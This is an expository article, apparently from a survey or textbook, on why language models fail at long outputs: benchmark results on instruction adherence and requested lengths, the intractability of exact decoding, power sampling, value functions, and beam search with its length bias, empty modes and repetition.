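When a long answer lacks something the user asked for, the model may have written the relevant section and ignored the instruction, or it may have stopped before reaching that section. Only the first suggests that the model lost track of the instruction. Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *LongGenbench*, measure the two separately. (*LongGenBench*, a 2024 benchmark with the same name, instead has models answer many questions in one output.)

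The tasks include a diary with an entry for every week of the year, a year of menus, a 100-floor skyscraper and a city of 100 blocks. Each prompt contains five instructions about a single place (a gym on the 34th floor), one about a range (shops on floors 1 to 9) and one that repeats (a garden on every tenth floor). There are versions meant to produce about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The following results come from four open models released in 2023 and 2024, with the 16,000-token version first in each cell:

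| Model | Sections completed | Instructions followed in sections written | Instructions followed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% → 63.1% | 34.4% → 43.3% | 29.2% → 26.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 94.3% → 66.2% | 29.7% → 34.4% | 27.1% → 21.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.0% → 60.5% | 34.4% → 36.3% | 27.2% → 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% → 77.6% | 23.4% → 28.9% | 22.0% → 20.6% |

Ten of the eleven models tested at both lengths scored lower overall on the longer version. But all eleven followed a larger share of the instructions in the sections they did write, so the lower overall scores come from unwritten sections.

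The middle column can rise on longer tasks without the models becoming more careful, because some models wrote only the sections that the prompt specifically mentioned. Phi-3.5, for example, completed 7.4% of the sections in the longer version but followed 62.9% of the instructions in the sections it wrote. Models that stop early also avoid the later sections, where instructions may be harder to follow. Wu and colleagues report that adherence declined once an output passed about 4,000 tokens. They suggest limits of attention and a shortage of long training examples as causes but test neither. Recurring instructions were the hardest to follow, which suggests that the models had trouble with counting as well as memory.

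Even in the shorter version, all of these models broke most of the instructions in the sections they wrote, so stopping early was not their only problem. Models also seem to follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that they became less likely to follow even a single instruction as a conversation went on, and the decline was much larger when users added several instructions over time.

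A model can also appear to break instructions because an output limit cut its message off. *Models Recall What They Violate*, a 2026 study of constraints in long conversations, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limit of 4,096 tokens per message, and 221 of 304 conversations reached it. In a repeat without the limit, adherence was slightly better according to one judging model but not clearly better according to another. Cut-off messages therefore explained few of the violations in that study.

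### Missing a requested length

A requested word count is itself an instruction, and models can miss it without having forgotten it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, asked 26 models for answers of 16 to 8,192 words in English, or the same number of characters in Chinese. An answer of exactly the right length scores 100. Otherwise, with d as the difference divided by the requested length,

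score = 100 × exp(−5d) if the answer is too short, or 100 × exp(−2d) if it is too long

An answer 20% too short scores 37, and one 20% too long scores 67. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average, 75.4, and stayed above 70 for requests of up to 2,048 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 70 for requests of up to 128 words, but its score fell from 81 to 37 between 256 and 2,048 words. For requests of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40, the score for an answer about 18% too short.

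The researchers also had models report the word counts of their answers. In the examples shown, models that fell short of a long target overestimated their counts. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its answer was a different length, so it evidently could still retrieve the instruction but had not counted the words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking drafted answers, counted the words and revised, which helped with short targets but not with long ones. Some models also stopped early or refused the task. When the target was 8,192 words, this happened in more than 10% of answers on average.

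A more recent benchmark, from *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), extends these tests to as many as 500 sections. Models had to start certain sections with a given letter, include a keyword in them and keep to a theme. The models, all released in 2025 or earlier, mostly managed this in texts of 5 to 50 sections. When 100 of 500 sections had such requirements, no model got more than 40 of them right.

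This count includes both broken instructions and unwritten sections, and the latter were probably numerous. In a simpler task, writing a 100-section story of about 20,000 words, GPT-4o mini averaged 7 sections and 959 words, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 21 sections and 1,854 words. Some models stopped with a polite closing phrase, while others skipped from an early section to the last.

He and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention to the instructions. In a diary task with 40 sections, attention normally spiked at the start of each new section. In Qwen2.5-3B, it fell to almost zero after about 1,500 tokens, and the model began repeating itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, an unusually large spike came just before the model skipped to the final section. He and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations. A model that has started repeating a sentence needs little information from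 the instructions to continue, so the loss of attention could be a result of the failure as well as its cause.

Their remedy changes the probabilities of a few tokens without altering attention. It blocks the end marker and common closing phrases until the last section, and it makes the next section's title much more likely once the current section is long enough. With this change, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 15,651 words for the 100-section story, compared with 445 without it. The model could therefore produce a long text, and had fallen short largely because it tended to end too soon. A judging model gave both versions the same quality score, 86.7%, but a score for 445 words is little evidence of whether the model could keep up that quality for 15,000.

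## Why the distribution over whole answers is hard to use

Blocking an end marker changes one token at a time, but most of what users want from a long answer, such as having every claim true and no section missing, depends on the whole answer. A language model assigns a joint probability to every possible answer. In principle, a program could use these probabilities to find the best answer or to sample only answers without errors.

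The joint probability of any one given answer is easy to compute, because the network processes the answer once and the program multiplies the token probabilities. The hard tasks range over all possible answers: finding the most probable one, adding up the probabilities of all answers with some property, or sampling only from answers with that property.

The easy calculation gives the probability of only one sequence of tokens, but the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. Llama 2 normally splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" spell the same word. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that computing a text's total probability over all splits is intractable. In most of the texts they tested, however, the standard split accounted for nearly all the probability.

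### Finding the most probable answer

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000ⁿ sequences of n tokens:

| Length in tokens | Possible sequences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 billion |
| 10 | about 10⁴⁷ |
| 100 | about 10⁴⁷⁰ |

Finding the most probable text is hard for a transformer because each token depends on the entire preceding text, not just because there are so many candidates. If each token depended only on the one before it, any two texts ending in the same token would have the same possible continuations. A program could then keep only the most probable text for each final token, and would never have to store more than 50,000 texts. This method is the Viterbi algorithm, a form of dynamic programming. It doesn't work for a transformer because texts with the same final token can continue differently, as "She was born in" and "The treaty was signed in" do. *Best-First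 Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) points out that, for such models, the computation needed for an exact search grows exponentially with the maximum length in the worst case.

In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that no shortcut is likely to work for every model. Their proof uses SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for m variables that make a logical formula true. They construct a model that first writes a random 0 or 1 for each variable. If these values satisfy the formula, the model then writes the end marker. Otherwise, it writes one of two filler tokens, each with probability ½, and then the end marker. An output that solves the formula has probability 1/2ᵐ, and any other output has half that. With ten variables, the probabilities are 1/1,024 and 1/2,048.

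Each next-token probability in this model is easy to compute, but finding the most probable output is NP-hard, because a method for finding it could also be used to solve SAT. A polynomial-time method would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows of such a method. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) had already proved a similar result for recurrent networks, an older type of language model, and showed that even finding a close approximation can be hard.

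These proofs concern the worst case, and a real model may be easier to search. Adding tokens to a text can never raise its joint probability, so once a search has found a complete answer with probability c, it can discard every partial answer with a lower probability. At any given length, at most 1/c partial answers can have a probability of c or more, because their probabilities sum to at most one. For a short translation with a probability of 1%, that leaves at most 100 candidates at each length. Long answers are hard to search partly because even the best of them is extremely improbable. If each token of a 500-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸, so the limit is more than 10⁴⁸ candidates at each length, which is far too many to search.

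### Keeping only the answers with a certain property

The same construction shows that adding up probabilities is hard. In Pachet and Roy's model, only outputs that solve the formula have exactly m + 1 tokens, so the total probability of outputs of that length is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. Computing this total means counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding one.

To condition on a property, a program discards every answer without it and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to one again. This is easy when the property is a fixed opening, because the program can write the opening and let the model continue. A fixed ending is much harder. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) notes, for example, that computing the total probability of sentences that end in "dog" means enumerating all of them.

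A common shortcut is to filter tokens one at a time. To keep the word "bad" out of an answer, a program can set the word's probability to zero at every step and rescale the other probabilities. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) explains why this differs from conditioning the distribution over whole answers on the word's absence. The filter keeps the word out, but it doesn't adjust the probabilities of early tokens for how likely they are to lead to "bad" later.

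The same thing can happen with false statements. Suppose a model begins a one-sentence biography with "She studied at" or "She worked as", each with probability 0.5. It then names the right university 10% of the time and the right occupation 90% of the time. With a filter that blocks false endings, the model still starts half its sentences with "She studied at". Without the filter, only 10% of its true sentences start that way, since the probability of a true sentence is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the university and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the occupation. The filter therefore makes the model write about the university five times as often as conditioning on truth would, even though the model usually gets the university wrong without the filter.

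Some methods replace the intractable total with an approximation. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) trained a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that allows dynamic programming, to imitate GPT-2. They then used the hidden Markov model's totals to steer GPT-2 towards sentences containing required words. This works because a simple model can track whether a word has appeared, though it could not track whether every claim is true.

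### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole answers

Choosing token by token also differs from choosing among whole answers when the aim is only to favour probable answers. Lowering the temperature to ½ squares the next-token probabilities and rescales them at each step, which gives a different distribution from squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling once.

Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to six complete answers, each with a joint probability of 0.1. Token B has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one answer, so that answer also has a joint probability of 0.4.

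| Method | Answers starting with A | Answers starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60% | 40% |
| Square the first-token probabilities | 69% | 31% |
| Square the whole-answer probabilities | 27% | 73% |

The second row compares 0.6² = 0.36 with 0.4² = 0.16. The third compares 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 with 0.4² = 0.16. Token A looks better at the first step because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its six answers, although each is much less probable than B's only answer.

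Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sampling from the sharpened joint distribution, also called the power distribution:

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z

Here α is greater than 1, and Z is the sum of p(y | x)^α over all possible answers. Z is intractable, but the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids computing it. The program starts with a draft, picks a random position, keeps the text before it and has the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts the new draft with probability

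min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new draft from the old one. Z would appear above and below the line, so it cancels. In the example with α = 2, if every rewrite starts from the first token and uses ordinary sampling, the program always accepts a move from an A answer to the B answer but accepts the reverse move only a quarter of the time. After many steps, 73% of its drafts start with B.

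Karan and Du tested this with α = 4 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. Local sharpening alone therefore produced most of the gain. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised the score to 78.5%.

The method needs more computation per token as answers get longer. Karan and Du extend the draft in blocks of 192 tokens and try ten rewrites after each block. For an answer of T tokens, the method generates about 10T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. That is 8.8 times at their average answer length of 679 tokens and 40 times at their maximum of 3,072.

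Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, avoid repeated rewriting. They show that the sharpened distribution chooses each next token v in proportion to

p(v | text so far)^α × ζ(v)

where ζ(v) is the sum of p(continuation | text so far, v)^α over all continuations. It is large when a token leads to a few probable continuations and small when it leads to many improbable ones. In the example, ζ is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 after A and 1 after B, which gives 0.36 × 1/6 = 0.06 and 0.16 × 1 = 0.16, as before. Their program estimates ζ from eight sampled continuations for each of the eight most probable candidates. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.8%, and the average time per problem fell from 2.5 minutes with Karan and Du's method to 0.22 minutes.

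Other researchers kept the rewriting but changed where it starts. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, argue that a few early decisions, such as the choice of proof strategy, determine much of an answer. If a model makes such a decision at token 20 of a 2,000-token answer, a random starting point is early enough to change it only 1% of the time. They instead start rewrites where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, which raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-7B from 67.4% to 71.9%. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also uses uncertainty to choose where to resample. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs a second, less sharpened series of drafts alongside the main one and sometimes swaps drafts between them, so the main series can reach answers it would rarely find alone.

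Karan and Du, Ji and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues tested mainly on problems in mathematics, programming and science. None of them measured factual precision in long prose.

### The value of a partial answer

The factor ζ corrects a local choice by taking into account where each token leads. A value function does this for any way of scoring answers. Let s(y) be the score of a complete answer, for example 1 if all its claims are true and 0 otherwise. The value of a partial answer is its expected final score if the model writes the rest in its usual way:

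V(y₁…yₕ) = E[s(y) | y₁…yₕ]

In the biography example, the value is 0.1 after "She studied at" and 0.9 after "She worked as".

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, explain that conditioning would be easy for a program that knew this function exactly. It would choose each token in proportion to

p(yₕ | x, y₁…yₕ₋₁) × V(y₁…yₕ)

For the two openings, this gives 0.05 and 0.45, or 10% and 90% after rescaling, exactly as conditioning requires.

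This also works for longer answers. The value of a partial answer is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Rescaling at step h therefore means dividing by V(y₁…yₕ₋₁). When the program multiplies the probabilities of all the steps, each value cancels against the same value in the next step, leaving

p(y | x) × s(y) / V(empty answer)

If acceptable answers score 1 and all others score 0, V(empty answer) is the total probability of all acceptable answers, so this is the distribution over answers conditional on the answer being acceptable. The program writes one token at a time and never has to search or go back.

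But V(empty answer) is also the kind of total that Pachet and Roy proved intractable. The value function moves all of the difficulty into this one quantity. Programs can estimate it by sampling continuations or training a network, but errors in these estimates can build up over a long answer.

A program looking for the mode needs a different kind of value. In *Uncertainty-Guided Optimization on Large Language Model Search Trees*, Grosse, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the value of a partial answer as the highest joint probability that any completion can reach. In the example with tokens A and B, this value is 0.1 after A and 0.4 after B. Computing it exactly is also infeasible, so they estimate it from assumptions about how concentrated the next-token probabilities usually are.

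### Resampling with a perfect checker

An example shows how much work a program can save by checking partial answers. Suppose a verifier detects every false claim, and each new claim has a 95% chance of being true, whatever came before it. The user wants an answer of 60 claims, all true.

A program could write whole answers until one contains no false claims. The chance that all 60 claims are true is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the program needs about 22 drafts on average, which contain about 1,300 claims. The expected number of drafts is one divided by the probability that a draft is acceptable, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes. If the program instead checks each claim right after writing it and redraws only the false ones, it writes 60/0.95, or about 63 claims on average.

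The table adds a third option, in which the program checks each claim immediately but restarts the whole answer when it finds an error. The figures are the average number of claims written.

| Claims wanted | Redraw whole answers | Start again at the first error | Redraw only the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56 | 36 | 21 |
| 60 | 1,302 | 414 | 63 |
| 200 | 5.7 million | 571,000 | 211 |

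Catching errors early helps, but keeping the text that has already passed helps far more in long answers. The computation needed grows exponentially with length when whole answers are redrawn, but only in proportion to length when each claim is redrawn separately. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a similar exponential gap can occur in more general settings, provided the program has access to the exact value function.

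In this example, a perfect checker is as good as the value function, because all true partial answers of the same length are equally likely to end well. Real partial answers can differ in how likely they are to end well, even when they are true and equally long. "She studied at" contains no false claim, so it passes the check, but the model then needs ten attempts on average to name the right university. If it never names the right one, the program will redraw forever unless it can also delete "She studied at". Deleting text and continuing from an earlier point is called backtracking. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) reports that a method that checked each token and could backtrack produced more distinct correct test cases for the same number of queries than methods without this combination.

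### High probability is not truth

The checker in this example correctly identifies which claims are true. A high model probability doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, so even an exact search for probable answers would not remove high-probability falsehoods. If a model gives a wrong birth year a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3, sharpening with α = 4 raises the share of wrong answers from 70% to 97%. Always choosing the more probable year raises it to 100%.

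Sharpening can make a model less accurate even when it usually gets the fact right. Suppose the six answers that start with A state the same true fact in different words, and the only answer that starts with B is false. Ordinary sampling gives a true answer 60% of the time, but squaring the whole-answer probabilities lowers this to 27%, because the true answer's probability is divided among six wordings.

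Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found a related problem with voting. They had each of three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters produce eight answers to each problem, then compared an ordinary vote with one that weighted the answers as the power distribution would with α = 4. Weighting lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was on olympiad-level mathematics, where Nemotron-4B fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% it scored using only the first of its eight answers.

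In one closely examined case, sharpening increased the average probability of a correct answer from 43.3% to 46.4%. But it increased the probability of the leading wrong answer more, so on average the correct answer went from leading by 13.2 percentage points to trailing by 7.2. These figures come from reweighting ordinary samples, not from drawing samples from the sharpened distribution. With only eight answers, a single one may often have had enough weight to decide the result, which would defeat the purpose of a vote.

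As α increases, the power distribution concentrates on the mode. In tests by Ji and colleagues, α values of 4 or 5 worked better than 8, which suggests that the mode is not reliably the best answer. But part of the decline may come from their estimates of ζ, which become noisier as α increases.

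## Beam search and what happens to it as outputs lengthen

Exact search for the mode, the output with the highest joint probability, is impractical for most long answers. Beam search, the usual approximation, follows several partial answers at once, so it can find a good answer whose first token greedy decoding would reject. It was the standard method in machine translation for years and works well there when it follows only a few candidates. As outputs lengthen, beam search misses the mode more often, and the mode itself becomes a worse answer.

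### The algorithm

The number of candidates the program keeps is the beam width, k. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, set out the procedure as follows:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Extend each unfinished candidate by every token in the vocabulary, multiplying its probability by that token's. Leave finished candidates, which end in the end marker, as they are.
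3. Keep the k most probable candidates and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the most probable candidate is a finished one.

Suppose a two-token answer can start with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). The most likely token after A has probability 0.4, and the most likely token after B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding, which is beam search with k = 1, picks A and ends with a joint probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With k = 2, beam search keeps both A and B, and at the next step it finds the answer that starts with B, which has a joint probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

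A beam of two can still miss the most probable answer. If three openings have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the program drops the third. If the most probable next tokens after those openings have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively, the dropped opening would have led to an answer with a probability of 0.225, while the best surviving answer has only 0.16.

The stopping rule in step 4 is safe because extra tokens can only lower a joint probability, so once a finished candidate leads, no unfinished one can overtake it. Some programs instead stop once they have k finished candidates, which is quicker but can miss a better one.

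With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 5, the program compares 250,000 continuations at every step, or 25 million for an answer of 100 tokens. The network has to process 5 candidates per step, but a graphics chip can do much of this in parallel. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, timed Llama-2-7B on answers of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Beam search and a close variant took 1.13 to 1.41 times as long as greedy decoding, and the ratio rose with length. Widening the beam soon stops being worth the extra computation, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a width of 2 to 5 as usually enough.

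### Why the search prefers short answers

Each token multiplies the joint probability by a number below one, so the probability of an answer falls as it gets longer. Suppose a model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 as the first token, which would make the answer empty. A fluent answer of n tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a joint probability of 0.7ⁿ. At 19 tokens this is 0.0011, slightly more than the empty answer. At 20 tokens it is 0.0008, and the empty answer is more probable from that length on. Search that maximises probability therefore favours short outputs, which is called length bias.

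If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The model would have to give the end marker an initial probability below that for the answer to be more probable than an empty one. If the end marker's initial probability were 0.001, sampling would produce an empty answer about once in a thousand attempts, which is a minor nuisance, but a search for the most probable answer would return an empty one every time.

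A narrow beam usually avoids the empty answer by accident. At the first step, the end marker competes with single tokens such as "The" and "She", and with a probability of 0.001 it is unlikely to be among the top five. The program therefore discards it before the other candidates grow long enough for their probabilities to fall below 0.001. A wider beam is more likely to keep it.

### Wider beams and worse translations

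Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested how beam width affects translation quality in eight translation directions. They scored quality with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. In almost every case, quality peaked at some width and then fell, mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian.

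A separate experiment in the same paper translated English sentences of different lengths into Spanish. The neural system beat an older statistical one on sentences of up to about 60 tokens. On sentences of 80 or more, its translations were only 86% as long as the human ones, while the older system's were 102% as long. Koehn and Knowles did not vary the beam width here, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the missing text was due to the search. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) connects the two findings. It reports that wide beams do especially strong damage on long sentences, and that the damage comes mostly from translations that break off early. Training sets with too many short sentences contribute to the problem.

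Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, traced the shortening to two steps. A wider beam covers more candidates, so an end marker appears earlier in one of them. Shorter candidates also have higher probabilities than longer ones, so the program picks one of the shortest from a set of candidates that are already too short. BLEU multiplies the score by a brevity penalty, e^(1 − 1/r), where r is the length of the translation divided by that of the human one. When r is 0.87, as in their system with a width of 5, the penalty alone removes 14% of the score. They point out that the lower score still reflects a real loss, because a translation at 75% of the proper length must have left something out.

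Wide beams can also make a translation system copy its input. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that an English–French system copied the English sentence instead of translating it in 2.6% of outputs with a beam width of 1 and 3.5% with a width of 20. Some training examples contained such copies. The first English word is an improbable way to start a French sentence, so only a wide beam keeps it, but once the copying has begun, each further word is easy to predict. When the researchers added copies to 10% of the training data, accuracy fell by more than half at every width except 1. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) reviews earlier work that found wide beams also worsen image captioning and summarisation.

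### Search errors and model errors

A bad output can come from a search error, where the search misses the output to which the model gives the highest probability (the mode), or from a model error, where the mode itself is bad. Telling them apart requires knowing the mode, which Stahlberg and Byrne found for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set.

Their exact search starts from the translation that beam search found and discards every partial translation that is less probable than the best complete one so far. It tries the end marker first at each step, so that it finds complete translations early and can discard more. The results for a standard transformer were:

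| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Model's best output missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search did well only because it failed to find these empty translations. A beam width of 100 took ten times as long as a width of 10 and still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. Both search failures and empty translations became more common with length, and for source sentences of more than 40 tokens the most probable translation was almost always empty. A larger and better-trained transformer reduced the problem, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

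Forbidding empty outputs did not stop translations from being too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still less than half the proper length. But when they fixed the length to that of the beam search output and searched exactly, the BLEU score was the same as for beam search, 37.0 on the sentences where this was feasible. So beam search's errors among translations of equal length did no measurable harm, and nearly all of the damage from better search came from comparing translations of different lengths.

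### Correcting for length

Programs usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities rather than multiply the probabilities themselves. Let S(y) be this sum for an output y of |y| tokens. Length normalisation ranks outputs by the average,

S(y) / |y|

which is equivalent to comparing the typical probability per token. The empty answer from the earlier example has an average of 0.001 and the fluent one 0.7, whatever its length. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, applies a length penalty of this kind to beam search by default.

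The average can rise as an answer grows, so the simple stopping rule is no longer safe. Yang and colleagues give a safe rule for searches that limit outputs to R tokens. A partial answer with a sum of S can never reach an average above S/R, because S can only fall and the length can be at most R. The program can therefore stop once S/R for the leading partial answer is no better than the average of the best finished one.

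Another method adds a fixed reward for every word. This needs tuning, since too small a reward leaves outputs short and too large a one makes them ramble. Yang and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the proper length L from the source sentence and subtracted a penalty from outputs that fell short of it:

S(y)/|y| + min(1 − L/|y|, 0)

An output of half the predicted length loses one point, which is like multiplying its average token probability by 0.37. The table gives the results for Chinese-to-English translation. Every row except the first is an average over beam widths of about 40.

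| Ranking | BLEU | Length relative to human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability, width 5 | 32.88 | 0.87 |
| Length normalisation | 34.26 | 0.88 |
| Length normalisation with the safe stopping rule | 35.14 | 0.91 |
| Average with predicted length | 36.22 | 0.99 |

With the predicted length, quality kept improving as the beam widened, and the gains were largest on long sentences. But a translation's length is fairly predictable, while the length of a report on a company is much harder to predict from the user's request.

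Length normalisation can also favour repetition in long text. If a model adds 80 tokens of repetition, each with a probability of 0.98, to a 20-token answer with an average token probability of 0.7, the average rises to 0.92 and the padded version ranks higher. Stahlberg and Byrne did not find this problem in translation, where exact search with normalisation gave outputs of about the right length. That method still scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search with a width of 10, and they conclude that normalisation hides the model's error without correcting it.

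### Empty modes in language models

Translation systems from 2019 were small and specialised. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran exact search on general language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions from a public collection. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to do so.

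The other modes were often good, especially for LLaMA on questions with one short factual answer, but some were useless in other ways. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 prompts, Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. Empty modes were more common for prompts whose reference answers were long. As length increased, the probability of an empty answer stayed about the same or fell, but the probability of each individual good answer fell much faster.

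Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model would have this problem. Suppose N good answers to a prompt are equally likely, and a small share ε of the training data consists of noise, divided equally among ten bad outputs. A perfect model gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. A bad output is the mode as soon as

ε > 10/(N + 10)

For a short sentence with 20 possible translations, the noise rate must reach one in three before a bad output becomes the most probable one. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which an author could write in perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ ways, a rate of 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. If one training example in a trillion were noise, sampling would produce a bad abstract once in a trillion attempts, but an exact search would return one every time. Repeated text, copied prompts and empty answers can all become the most probable output in this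 way, because there are few ways to produce them. Yoshida and colleagues call them low-entropy distractors.

Noise that takes many different forms has the opposite effect. Suppose every word in a 100-word story has a 10% chance of being misspelt. A sampled story contains ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word is misspelt.) The mode has no mistakes, because each word is most likely to be spelt correctly. By the same reasoning, searching for probable text should remove factual errors that vary between attempts but keep false statements that the model makes consistently.

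The argument shows that even a perfect model can have a bad mode, not that today's models are free of error. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey, describes two other explanations researchers have given. One is that even the most likely output has so little probability that tiny errors in the model's estimates decide which output comes first. The other, from information theory, is that the mode is unlike the outputs a model usually produces. For example, if a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet a normal sequence contains about ten tails. Aboulalaâ makes the corresponding point about text, that the most probable sequence is the most predictable and therefore the least informative.

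### Searching among answers of one length

If good answers rank just below a few bad ones in probability, a program could exclude the bad ones and search the rest. Yoshida and colleagues did this for a translation model and a small story-writing model by finding the most probable output of each fixed length. For a Chinese headline reporting that a bomb in a Thai tourist area had killed four people, the translation model's most probable output overall was empty. Its most probable 4-token output was "Four people died", and its most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." The empty output was only about five times as probable as the 12-token one.

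These outputs were nearly always fluent and on topic when they were long enough, so removing the empty output did not just expose another kind of nonsense. But exact search was limited to 12 tokens because it becomes too slow for longer outputs.

For realistic lengths, Yoshida and colleagues used beam search with a classifier that predicts from a partial output whether the finished one will have the desired property a. The score of a partial output becomes

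S(partial output) + log P(a | partial output)

They compared this with ordinary beam search that blocks the end marker until the target length. The blocked version often broke off mid-sentence because it had no information about the remaining length. With a beam width of 5 and the length of the human translation as the target, the classifier version found the more probable output 62.5% of the time, against 26.4% for the blocked version. It also scored higher on a learned measure of meaning, 63.9 to 59.9, while BLEU was almost the same. The program needed the human translation's length in advance, so this was a test of the idea, not a usable translation system.

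Controlling length alone could not fix LLaMA-7B, whose modes (its most probable outputs) were bad in several ways, so the classifier predicted whether a separate quality-scoring model would rate the answer as good. On 248 short prompts, human raters preferred the guided answers 55.0% of the time and the ordinary beam search answers 30.5% of the time. The quality model also scored the guided answers higher when ordinary beam search had produced a non-empty answer, so the improvement did not come only from avoiding empty answers. However, that model had supplied the classifier's training labels, so its scores are less independent than the raters' judgments. Ranking beams with a verifier extends this approach from poor text to false statements, but introduces errors when the verifier misjudges partial answers.

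### Repetition and text that does not end

Repetition is the other common failure of probability-maximising search. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a model tends to give the next repetition a very high probability. A loop of 100 tokens at 0.99 each has a joint probability of 0.37, compared with 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 100 tokens of ordinary prose at 0.7 each. Beam search produced very repetitive text in the GPT-2 experiments by Arora and colleagues.

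Beam search does better with models trained to follow instructions. Shi and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue news articles and scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, with 100 as the best score. Beam search scored 41 with the base model and 71 with the chat version, while temperature sampling scored 95 with the base model and 84 with the chat version. On passages from Wikipedia, beam search with the chat model beat temperature sampling, 87 to 80. They saw far fewer repetitions in the chat model's text and suggest that its training examples contained few of them.

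Loops can also keep a text from ending. Suppose the next repeated token in a loop always has a probability of 0.98, the end marker has 0.01, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.01. Sampling leaves the loop after 50 tokens on average. Greedy decoding never leaves it. With beam search, the outcome depends on the stopping rule. If the search runs until a finished answer is the most probable candidate, it continues the loop for 228 tokens before the loop's probability falls below that of the first finished answer. With length normalisation it may continue up to the length limit, because each repeated token improves the loop's average score per token. If it stops once it has k finished answers, it needs only a few more steps.

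This arithmetic probably explains a result in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025). Beam search with a width of 5 eliminated all three kinds of repetition that had caused trouble in a production system, but only with early stopping on. Beam width and temperature mattered much less than early stopping. The paper describes beam search as a treatment for the symptom, because it doesn't change the model's tendency to repeat itself.

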